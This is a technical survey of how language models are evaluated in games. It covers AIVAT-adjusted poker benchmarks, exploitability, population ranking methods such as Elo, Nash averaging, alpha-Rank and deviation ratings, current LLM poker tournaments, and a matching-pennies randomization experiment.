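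GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished their matches ahead in chips and would have looked like winners without AIVAT. GPT-5.4 was ahead by 29.1 bb/100. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held cuts this to 5.5. GPT-5.4 had also gained 9.6 from favourable cards and 13.8 from GTO Wizard AI's random choices, and subtracting both leaves −17.8.

The scores of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are too close to rank. They differ by 1.8 bb/100, but the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 3.7²), or about 4.8. If the true difference is 1.8, a tester would need about 136,000 hands per model, costing roughly $80,000, for an even chance of detecting it with 95% confidence. GPT-5.3's lead of 14.8 bb/100 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear, at almost four standard errors. The effect of reasoning is also clear, since GPT-5.4 lost about 40 bb/100 more without it.

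The company has a commercial interest in its program looking strong, and it also deals the cards and calculates the adjustments. Outsiders can't inspect the value function, but they can roughly check the adjusted results against the actual results, since the two should agree on average. Across the 19 players with detailed results, the actual results are 1.7 bb/100 lower on average, well within what luck would produce, so the adjustment doesn't seem to favour the company's program. The claim that GTO Wizard AI has close to zero exploitability is harder to check, and Provost and colleagues give no measurement of it. Beating Slumbot is weak evidence for this claim, because an earlier version of Slumbot was exploitable for more than 318 bb/100.

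### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread the suits in about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Most of these errors came at the start of a hand and then affected its later decisions. Provost and colleagues saw this in every model they tested. Older models made cruder errors. GPT-4 once read a board of three fives, a six and a two as five of a kind.

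The models also mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and faced a raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An observant opponent could conclude that a second raise meant a strong hand, and fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt this way, so GPT-5.3's predictability hurt it only where a particular call or raise was also an EV mistake. Provost and colleagues think this predictability probably makes the models highly exploitable, but they did not measure exploitability.

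The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the models to maximize their expected value against an opponent that approximates a Nash equilibrium. Mixing actions gains nothing against such an opponent, so a model that always chose the action it thought best was following its instructions. To find out whether a model can play unpredictably, a tester would have to tell it that its opponent might adapt.

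### Adding expert rules

In May 2026, Li, Wang and Huang tested whether models play better with expert guidance. Their system, PokerSkill, puts a conventional program between the game and the model. At each decision it works as follows:

1. The program reads the cards and the betting. It classifies the hand into one of 23 types and the betting into one of about 60 patterns.
2. It retrieves advice on that situation from a library written by experienced players.
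3. It calculates how many more bets the hand is strong enough to make or call, and lists the reasonable actions.
4. The model chooses from the list.

They played at least 5,000 hands per agent against GTO Wizard AI, and took some of the plain-prompt results from the original benchmark. In bb/100:

| Model | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high reasoning) | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 57% |
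| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 49% |
| Rules only, no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

The paper describes the ± figures as single standard errors in one place and as 95% margins in another. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are statistically significant, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

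Li, Wang and Huang believe that models have learned the relevant poker concepts but have trouble choosing which one to apply in a given situation. Their results fit this explanation, but PokerSkill also interprets the cards for the model, which should prevent many of the errors that Provost and colleagues found. Testing a version that described the cards correctly but gave no advice would help separate the two effects.

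The last row of the table shows what the score leaves out. Without a language model, the program takes the first action on its list. It scored the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt, although anyone with the published code could predict its every move from its cards. The two agents lose about the same total amount through EV mistakes, but one could easily be far more exploitable than the other. The rules-only program is also fast enough to test with local best response using little compute, which might show how large its frequency mistakes are.

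The full PokerSkill system's rules limit how many bets a model can make with each type of hand, so an opponent who has read them could rule out many weak hands after a series of large bets. The guidance might therefore improve a model's score while making the model easier to exploit.

### Letting the model call a solver

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to send each decision to a poker solver and use the answer. They tested this system, ToolPoker, in Leduc poker and limit hold'em, which are much smaller games than the no-limit version in the benchmark.

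They were motivated by errors they had found in models playing without tools. The models relied on rules of thumb and misjudged the strength of their hands. Their actions also sometimes contradicted their own reasoning. For example, one small model correctly explained why it should fold a weak hand, then raised.

Over 100 games against a near-equilibrium opponent, the results in chips were:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc poker | Limit hold'em |
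|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on expert play, no solver | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Lin and colleagues attribute ToolPoker's remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver, but 100 games are too few to show that it loses on average. In a Leduc game with similar stakes, Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.5 chips per game, which implies 35 chips for the total over 100 games. Lin and colleagues removed some of this luck by replaying the same deals with the seats swapped, but a loss of 3 chips is still very close to a tie.

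We would expect a near-tie when the solver makes the decisions, so the result is weak evidence about the model's own strategy. ToolPoker's exploitability also depends on whether it samples actions from the solver's recommended probabilities or always takes the most likely action. This choice mattered greatly for Yu's Pokémon agent, but both versions of ToolPoker might do equally well in these matches. Leduc poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, which would settle the question.

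### Whether newer models are harder to exploit

OpenAI's models improved from −136 to −16 bb/100 in less than three years. GPT-5.5's later score of −13.2 is slightly better, but the difference from GPT-5.3 is within the margin of error. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* reported that no major model had beaten the program. The newest scores for named models come from PokerSkill's experiments in April and May 2026, so they don't cover models released later in the year.

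This progress shows that models lose much less to EV mistakes than they did in 2023. It is weaker evidence that they have become harder to exploit. Allowing for chance, GPT-4's exploitability was at least 110 bb/100 and GPT-5.3's is at least 10. But GPT-5.3 could still be as exploitable as GPT-4 if a best response would win about another 100 bb/100 from its frequency mistakes. That is quite possible, given how much Slumbot lost to local best response.

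Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark evaluates only EV mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't model its opponents. They say that measuring exploitability would require an opponent that does.

Over several years, the exploitability of the University of Alberta's limit hold'em programs and their losses to Cepheus fell together, with the 2009 program as an exception. This is a reason to expect some improvement in language models too. However, the Alberta team designed its programs to approximate an equilibrium, while a language model that gets better at picking the single best action for each hand may remain just as predictable.

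### What an adaptive opponent would add

An adaptive opponent would start from equilibrium play, track the model's habits and change its strategy to exploit them. The benchmark's prompt covers only the current hand, so the opponent could learn over thousands of hands while the model could not adjust.

A model's habits before the first public cards are dealt would be the easiest to learn, because those situations come up most often. If a model raises again 10% of the time, the opponent could estimate that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points from 500 opportunities. Most later situations are too rare for this, so the opponent would have to group similar ones together.

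An experiment in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) suggests how much of an agent's exploitability an opponent might miss. The program tested departs from equilibrium only as far as the evidence supports, and it limits how exploitable it becomes in the process. After 800 hands, it had found a reliable way to profit from 13 of 24 simulated opponents. Its average gain over equilibrium play was 0.209, compared with 1.169 for a best response with full knowledge of each opponent, so a tester who relied on it would have found only about 18% of the available profit.

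The limit on the program's own exploitability doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to a larger gain, since a method that took much greater risks gained only 0.227. A tester could drop the limit anyway, because a fixed model can't change its play to exploit the tester, but playing more hands would probably help more.

AIVAT would still work with an opponent that changes its strategy between hands, as long as the tester knows the opponent's action probabilities before each action. But the average result would combine early hands, when the opponent knew little, with later ones. A better test would let the opponent learn for 5,000 hands, freeze its strategy, and measure its winnings over 5,000 new hands. At the benchmark's prices, this would cost about $3,800 against GPT-5.4, a hundredth of what it would cost to train an opponent from scratch over a million hands.

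## Ranking agents within a population

In poker, testers can measure a model against a near-perfect program. Most games have no such program, so testers have the agents play one another and rank them by the results. For a language model, testers need only its moves, not the probabilities behind them. However, the rankings depend on which agents take part.

### Elo ratings, cycles and copies

The most widely used ranking method is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player has a rating r, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

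p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

In the Elo system, a 400-point gap means predicted odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated player. After each game, the winner takes K × (1 − p̂) points from the loser, where p̂ is the predicted probability of that win and K is usually 16 or 32, so surprising results move the ratings most. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo is in effect a refined average win rate and has the weaknesses of an average.

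Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three agents win half of their games, so they get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points each time.

Adding a copy of C to the field changes the Elo ratings, even though no agent plays differently. B now has two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 57%, while A's falls to 43%. Elo therefore rates B 70 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 60% of the time, when B actually wins 30%. As the number of copies grows, this prediction approaches 84%.

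Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three real Go programs: two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, here called A and B, and a program called Zen. A beat B in 70% of games, B beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat A in 60% of games. Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The researchers corrected the predictions by giving each program two extra numbers that describe its place in a cycle, but copies of a program can still distort the ratings.

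Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the population contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time.

Tests of language models often include near-copies of the same model. A leaderboard may list several versions of one company's model, or one model at several reasoning settings, and these may well play similarly. A developer whose agent does well against one model could raise the agent's rating by entering more versions of that model.

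### Meta-games and Nash averaging

A meta-game is a table of average results between whole agents, which researchers analyse as if choosing an agent were a single move. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives Go as an example. The full game has far too many positions to analyse, but a meta-game of seven Go programs is a seven-by-seven table. Testers rarely know the exact averages, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out, so they estimate them from a sample of games.

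Balduzzi and colleagues use a meta-game to remove the effect of copies. Their method, Nash averaging, converts each win rate p into a score:

Aᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ))

An even contest scores 0, a 70% win rate scores 0.85 and a 30% win rate scores −0.85. Two imaginary players each choose a mix of agents, and one wins whatever the other loses. An agent's rating is its average score against the equilibrium mix p*:

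nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p*ⱼ

With A, B and C in the population, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. A gains ⅓ × 0.85 against B and loses the same amount against C, so its rating is 0. B and C are also rated 0.

With the copy added, A and B keep their weights of one third, and the two copies of C get one sixth each. A's rating is ⅓ × 0.85 − ⅙ × 0.85 − ⅙ × 0.85, which is still 0. Any other split of C's third between the copies would also be an equilibrium. Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the most evenly spread weights, which makes the answer unique.

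However, a small change in win rates can make the ratings jump. Suppose A still beats B and B still beats C 70% of the time, but A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the cycle remains and all three agents tie at 0. If C wins 49.9%, no agent beats A, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B's rating then drops to −0.85 because only its results against A still count. A tester would need about a million games between A and C to tell these two cases apart.

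A high rating also does not guarantee low exploitability. If a rock-paper-scissors population has one agent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, the equilibrium of the meta-game is to choose the paper agent every time, but anyone who plays scissors would beat it in every round. As with an abstraction in poker, the equilibrium is safe only against opponents included in the smaller game, and a meta-game includes only the agents entered in it.

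### Ranking by simulated evolution

The α-Rank method of Omidshafiei and colleagues ranks agents by how long each would survive in a simple model of evolution. In the version for two-player games where both sides have the same options, it works as follows:

1. Start with a population of m players who all use the same agent.
2. Occasionally, let one player switch to a different agent at random.
3. Let players copy one another, favouring whichever agent scores better, until the newcomer has either taken over the population or died out.
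4. Repeat indefinitely, and rank the agents by the share of time that the population spends using each.

The newcomer's chance of taking over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is the newcomer's payoff against the existing agent minus the existing agent's payoff against the newcomer. If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m. The number α sets how strongly players favour the better agent. The method uses a large α, so a better newcomer almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does.

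In the three-agent cycle, the population spends a third of its time on each agent. A copy of C upsets this balance. Two agents can now displace A, so a population that uses A lasts half as long as before, while one that uses B lasts just as long. The table compares the three methods with a plain average after the copy joins:

| Method | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 43% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
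| Elo, relative to the average | −35 | +35 | 0 | 0 |
| α-Rank, share of time | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So α-Rank puts B first, as Elo does. Unlike Nash averaging, it also gives a single answer in general-sum games and games with many players, where equilibria are hard to compute and there may be several. But the computation grows with the number of possible line-ups, which multiplies with each extra seat. With 17 agents, a ten-seat game has about two trillion possible line-ups.

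### Counting games as votes

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues rank agents using methods from voting theory. They treat each game or task as a voter with preferences among the agents, and use a voting rule to combine these preferences into a ranking. Unlike Nash averaging, this doesn't require scores from different tasks to be on a comparable scale.

They also object that Nash averaging can ignore most of the available evidence, because its equilibrium concentrates on the tasks that agents find hardest. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players and 54 Atari video games, found that a human player tied with the best programs, and concluded that the usual set of games favours programs. One could equally object that the method discarded many games in which programs do well.

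Lanctot and colleagues recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries. For every pair of agents, it subtracts the votes for one from the votes for the other. These margins become the payoffs of a zero-sum meta-game, and the equilibrium gives each agent a share of the win. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, each by 40 votes over 100 games, each agent gets a third. If a copy of C were added, the two would share C's third. To rank the remaining agents, the method removes those with a share of the win and solves the game again without them.

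Of the nine voting rules compared, only maximal lotteries had all three desired properties. This rule always selects an agent that beats every other agent head to head, if there is one. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the other agents' chances of being selected. And if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, combining the groups doesn't change the result.

Adding copies of a task changes the result because each copy counts as another voter. Lanctot and colleagues consider this useful, since it lets testers give more weight to the tasks they care about.

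Voting discards the size of each win, which can matter a lot in poker. If every hand is a vote, a player who wins one chip in each of nine hands and loses 20 in the tenth gets 90% of the votes while losing an average of 1.1 chips per hand. Counting each long match as one vote would reduce this problem but leave far fewer votes.

### Deviation ratings and language models

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended resistance to copies to general-sum games with any number of players. Their method replaces the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute. Imagine a referee who draws a complete line-up of agents, one for each player, from a probability distribution σ that everyone knows. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player could gain, on average, by ignoring the referee and always using the same agent. For player p, the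 gain from always using agent a′ is

δₚ(a′) = Σ over a of σ(a) [Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a)]

where a is the line-up, a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it, and Gₚ is player p's payoff.

Many distributions usually meet this condition. Marris and colleagues choose the one that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible. They then fix the gains that cannot go any lower and repeat the calculation for the remaining agents. An agent's rating is the gain from switching to it, which is always zero or negative. Adding an exact copy of an agent changes no ratings, because it only duplicates a condition that the equilibrium already meets. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

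Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. They set up a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The third player earns more when the task separates the two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each was strong on different tasks. Claude, for example, was strong at writing code, and Gemini at summarizing. The researchers argue that when no model is best at everything, any ranking of the leaders depends on further assumptions about which tasks matter.

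In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how easily someone could manipulate such ratings. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare answers from 17 models to 500 prompts, then added repeats of prompts on which Gemini's own answers had done badly. After 250 repeats, Gemini's Elo rating had fallen from first place to far down the ranking. Their equilibrium ratings, which also treat evaluation as a three-player game, still ranked it first after 500 repeats. Gemini was judging its own answers, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, but the finding that the repeats affected the two kinds of rating differently doesn't depend on a fair judge.

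The guarantee covers only exact copies. When Liu and colleagues added prompts that were similar but not identical, the equilibrium rankings changed gradually. They found that the three top models gained most from comparisons with models in their own families. They suggest that companies may decide to release a model partly because it beats their earlier or smaller ones. If so, including a company's older models alongside its newest one could inflate the newest one's score under any method that averages over all opponents.

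These experiments rank models by the quality of their answers, but the same calculation works for any table of results, including results from models that bargain with one another. The main obstacle is filling the table, which took Liu and colleagues more than half a million judgments for 17 models and 500 prompts.

### A panel of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues uses a fixed panel of opponents to estimate both average and worst-case results. The panel consists of 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others look for patterns in the opponent's play.

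A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each program can see every earlier round. The benchmark reports three figures:

- **Population return** is the agent's average winnings per match against an opponent drawn at random from the panel.
- **Within-population exploitability** is the most that any member of the panel wins from the agent.
- **Aggregate score** is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

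The next table shows some of the results:

| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniformly random | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Uniformly random play is safe but wins nothing. Its figure of 9.3 is due to luck, because the highest of 43 noisy averages tends to be too high. A learning program trained against a copy of itself performed almost the same, with a return of −0.5.

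Greenberg, which won the second competition, earns 288 a match and loses at most about 4. It extends the method of Iocaine Powder, the winner of the first. Iocaine Powder makes several predictions of the opponent's next move, some from how often the opponent has played each move and others from similar sequences earlier in the match. It turns each prediction into six strategies. For example, one beats the predicted move, and another beats an opponent who expects that reply. It then plays whichever strategy would have earned the most so far. Random guessing is also an option, which gives the program a safe fallback when its predictions fail.

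The choice to weight the average and the worst case equally in the aggregate score affects the ranking. Phasenbott earns more than Biopic on average but ranks below it because one opponent beats Phasenbott by 112. A tester who cared mainly about ordinary opponents would put Phasenbott ahead.

Adding ten more copies of a program that always plays rock would raise the population return of any agent good at spotting repetition, but it would leave within-population exploitability unchanged, because a copy can't win more than the original. Adding a new kind of opponent can raise within-population exploitability or leave it the same, but can't lower it.

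### How much the panel misses

Within-population exploitability is a lower bound on exploitability, and Lanctot and colleagues checked how tight it is. They trained eight learning programs against each member of the panel and recorded the highest winnings. These averaged 420 a match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the panel. Within-population exploitability was therefore 75% of the exploitability measured with trained opponents, and it took much less computation to measure. For most individual programs, the share was between 50% and 100%.

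The trained opponents may also have missed much of Greenberg's exploitability. Someone with a copy of Greenberg's code could run it during the match to predict its moves, and win every round in which it wasn't choosing at random. No member of the panel can do this, so a loss of about 4 doesn't show how Greenberg would do against an opponent who had studied it.

An early language-model agent, described by Lanctot and colleagues in 2023, is a clearer example. They gave Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, the moves so far and asked it to predict the opponent's next one. The agent then always played the move that beats the prediction. It earned 201 a match, and the best opponent in the panel won 46 from it. But the procedure has no randomness, so an opponent running the same model could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. The 46 won by the panel's best opponent is therefore less than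 5% of the agent's true exploitability.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Gemma 3, a newer open-weight model. The 27-billion-parameter version earned 193 and lost up to 67, for an aggregate score of 126, compared with Chinchilla's 155. Neither result shows what current models can do, because both agents used the language model only to predict the next move. A current reasoning model could itself decide how much to randomize.

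A panel also becomes less useful as a test once developers train against it. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learning program against all 43 opponents, and it earned about 220 a match. When they trained it against 33 of them and tested it against the other ten, it earned only 120 to 130. The panel's programs are public, so a high score could come more from familiarity with these opponents than from an ability to exploit new ones.

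### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that exploits an opponent becomes exploitable itself. An agent that plays paper with probability λ and otherwise plays uniformly at random wins λ per round on average against an opponent who always plays rock, but loses λ if the opponent switches to scissors. When the opponent's weakness is smaller, the agent gains less for the same risk. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, it gains only λ/4 per round.

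In a long match, the agent can improve these terms by increasing λ while it is winning and returning to uniform play when it starts to lose. Greenberg's results suggest that this works very well against opponents who are not expecting it.

The opponents an agent trains against also affect the balance. Hennes and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a series of rock-paper-scissors programs, each of which had to beat the equilibrium mix of a meta-game among the earlier ones. When an evolutionary search refined each program over many versions, the final mix earned 50 a match from the panel and lost up to 25. When the model revised its programs in a simpler loop and could read the opponents' code, the final mix earned 160 and lost up to 38. The difference in exploitability is within the margin of error, but the difference in earnings is clear. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop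 out of the equilibrium mix, so a thorough search gets little reward for finding ways to exploit them.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (May 2026) try to get both benefits directly in *AlphaExploitem*. Their program plays Kuhn and Leduc poker and learns from earlier hands against the same opponent. One neural network summarizes each completed hand, another looks for patterns across the summaries, and a separate part of the program handles the current hand. During training, the program faced strong earlier versions of itself, a wider set of past versions, and hand-written opponents with obvious flaws, such as raising or folding almost every time.

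To see how much the program gained from remembering earlier hands, Murgoci and colleagues hid them from it in some tests. The results are in big blinds per hand:

| Opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, new | +1.16 | +0.52 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, new | +0.10 | +0.03 |

In Leduc, about half of the program's winnings came from remembering earlier hands, and it did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones. It seems to have learned to recognize general styles of bad play. But the new opponents were variations on the same styles, so this was an easier test than facing an unfamiliar kind of player.

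The evidence that the program stays safe is weaker. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, which shows that it makes few EV mistakes. Like the language models' results against GTO Wizard's program, this result does not measure frequency mistakes. An opponent could also deceive a program that adapts by folding too often for 50 hands, waiting for the program to start bluffing more, and then calling. Nearly all the test opponents kept to one fixed style, so the tests could not reveal this weakness.

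Leduc is small enough for a tester to calculate the adaptive program's exploitability exactly after any particular record of earlier hands, because its play in the next hand is then an ordinary Leduc strategy. Repeating this for records against a cautious player, a reckless player and an equilibrium player would show how exploitable the program becomes when it adapts to each. The result would not cover an opponent who plans over many hands. Testing that case would require training an exploiter against the adaptive program itself.

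### Current tournaments for language models

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle launched in 2025, ranks language models by having them play games against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the addition of poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026. The chess leaderboard uses Elo ratings, while the Werewolf leaderboard lists an "Equilibrium Rating", which appears to be a game-theoretic measure of the kind described above. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on both leaderboards at the time.

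In the poker event, the top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a heads-up no-limit hold'em knockout. The result of a knockout can depend heavily on the draw. Suppose A, B and C form the same 70% cycle as before, and a fourth agent, D, loses to everyone. Whichever of the three meets D in the semi-final wins the tournament 58% of the time, while the other two win 21% of the time each. A leaderboard in which every model plays every other avoids this problem, but a model's average result still depends on which other models are included.

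Luck is harder to remove when two language models play each other. A tester doesn't have either player's action probabilities, so AIVAT can correct only for the cards. In the experiment by Burch and colleagues, correcting only for the cards left a standard deviation of about 10.7 big blinds per hand. If hands between language models vary as much, a tester needs about 44,000 hands to establish an advantage of 10 bb/100 with 95% confidence. Ranking eight models would take 28 pairings, or 1.2 million hands. Running GPT-5.4 in its seven matches would cost about $117,000 at its price in the GTO Wizard benchmark. Playing every deal twice with the seats swapped would reduce the number of hands, but probably not enough to make the ranking cheap.

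The Poker Agent benchmark from Vals AI seats ten models at one table. Its December 2025 ranking covers 17 models and 20,000 hands, with GPT-5.2 in first place. Each game lasts 100 hands, and a model that loses all its chips is out until the next game. Vals AI ranks the models in each game by their final chips and order of elimination, then updates their ratings with TrueSkill. TrueSkill is a relative of Elo that handles games with many players and tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

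Because TrueSkill uses only the order of finish, winning by one chip counts as much as winning by a thousand. A model that aimed to maximize its expected chips could therefore rank below one that avoided risk and survived. TrueSkill also gives each model a single skill level, so it can't represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

The ranking also depends on which other models are playing. According to Vals AI, Llama 4 Maverick played many hands, seldom raised and won few of the hands that went to a showdown. When a game includes such a weak player, a model can rank highly by winning that player's chips faster than the others do. This skill differs from being hard to exploit, and the ranking might change if a stronger model replaced the weak player.

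Vals AI took steps to limit the effects of luck and position. Ten models first played 100 games, using ten sets of shuffled cards with ten seating arrangements for each. New models then joined tables of existing ones for at least 50 games each. The system for selecting their opponents favours models whose ratings are uncertain or close to the newcomer's. Uncertainty mostly determines the choice in practice, since a rating gap of 130 points, about the distance from an average model to GPT-5.2, lowers a model's selection score by only around 10%.

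Even so, 20,000 hands make only 200 games, and there are 19,448 ways to choose ten models from 17. That is too few games to fill in a complete meta-game, so testers can't check directly whether a different line-up would reverse the order. Vals AI reports that the same model's final chips varied widely between sets of cards. GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below GPT-5, and then GPT-5.2 came first. The models may have changed that much, but luck and different opponents could also explain part of the difference.

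A ranking also depends on the measure used. *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models and scored them on chips won and on nine skills, such as choosing sensible bet sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 sessions and ended $15,730 ahead, but ranked fifth on its average skill score. Letting the models keep notes between sessions helped some and hurt others, so a ranking can also depend on how much memory the tournament allows.

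## Estimating a language model's strategy from its replies

A tournament shows how an agent's moves did against particular opponents. To calculate what a best response would win, a tester also needs the probabilities behind those moves. A poker program can report its own. A language model that answers immediately with one letter has a definite probability for each letter, but most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the action depends on what they wrote. The probability of an action a is then

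P(a) = Σ over r of P(r) × P(a | r)

where r runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write. Nobody can add up that many terms, so the tester sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers.

Estimating a probability by counting takes many replies. If the true probability is one half, an estimate from 120 replies has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 480 replies. At 120 replies per information set, a tester would need 1,440 replies for Kuhn poker and almost three million for liar's dice with one die each. Local best response also needed so many queries because it had to query every possible hand. Experiments that estimate whole strategies therefore use very small games.

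### What the tested agent includes

A strategy estimated from a model's replies applies only to the configuration tested, and small changes to the configuration can change the strategy. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) gave two older models three descriptions of the same bluffing game. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with 8% of its low values when the game was presented as a story about claims and challenges, but with 67% under a formal description of the payoffs and 65% under a bare one. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 58–59% of its low values under all three. The cause of GPT-4o-mini's change is unclear, since only the story used the word "bluff" and the other two prompts also displayed the range of legal claims more prominently.

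A model's replies also depend on how the actions are labeled and on temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is. Foster found that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Qwen3.8 27B gave almost the same answer every time to 122 of 216 versions of a prompt at a low temperature, but to only 2 at the highest usable temperature.

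The agent under test therefore has to include:

- the model version, with its reasoning and temperature settings
- the exact prompt, including the labels and order of the actions
- any record of earlier rounds that the model can see
- any tools it can use
- the program that converts its reply into a move

A change to any of these produces a new agent, which may have a different exploitability.

### Six models in a game of matching pennies

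Foster's experiment, published in November 2026, is the most direct measurement so far of what an opponent can gain from a language model's failure to randomize. It uses a game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people in 2001. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match:

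| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row gets ku, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

Here u is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8. No money changed hands.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns (1 + p)u on average from Right and (2 − p)u from Left. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, Column would always choose the better side, and Row would then want to change strategy. The multiplier k doesn't appear in Column's payoffs, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half of the time, however large the prize for Top is. Column adjusts to k instead, by playing Left with probability 1/k.

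This is counterintuitive, and people get it wrong. At k = 8, 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects played Top.

Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles. The prompt listed the payoffs and described the game as a one-time decision against another participant. It did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize.

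Foster wrote 12 versions of every prompt to separate a model's strategy from any preference for a particular label or list position. The versions covered every combination of three pairs of letters as labels, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and two orders for listing the actions. The public-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times, always in a fresh conversation.

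With reasoning on, all six models behaved like the human subjects. At k = 8 they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies as Row. Foster then repeated the experiment with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 on request. The model decided whether to call the tool and what to do with the number. The next table shows how much an opponent could gain, as a percentage of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all the prizes:

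| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Decisions at k = 8 in which the model used the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | 99% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 85% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 56% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 38% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 2% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
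| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 93% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

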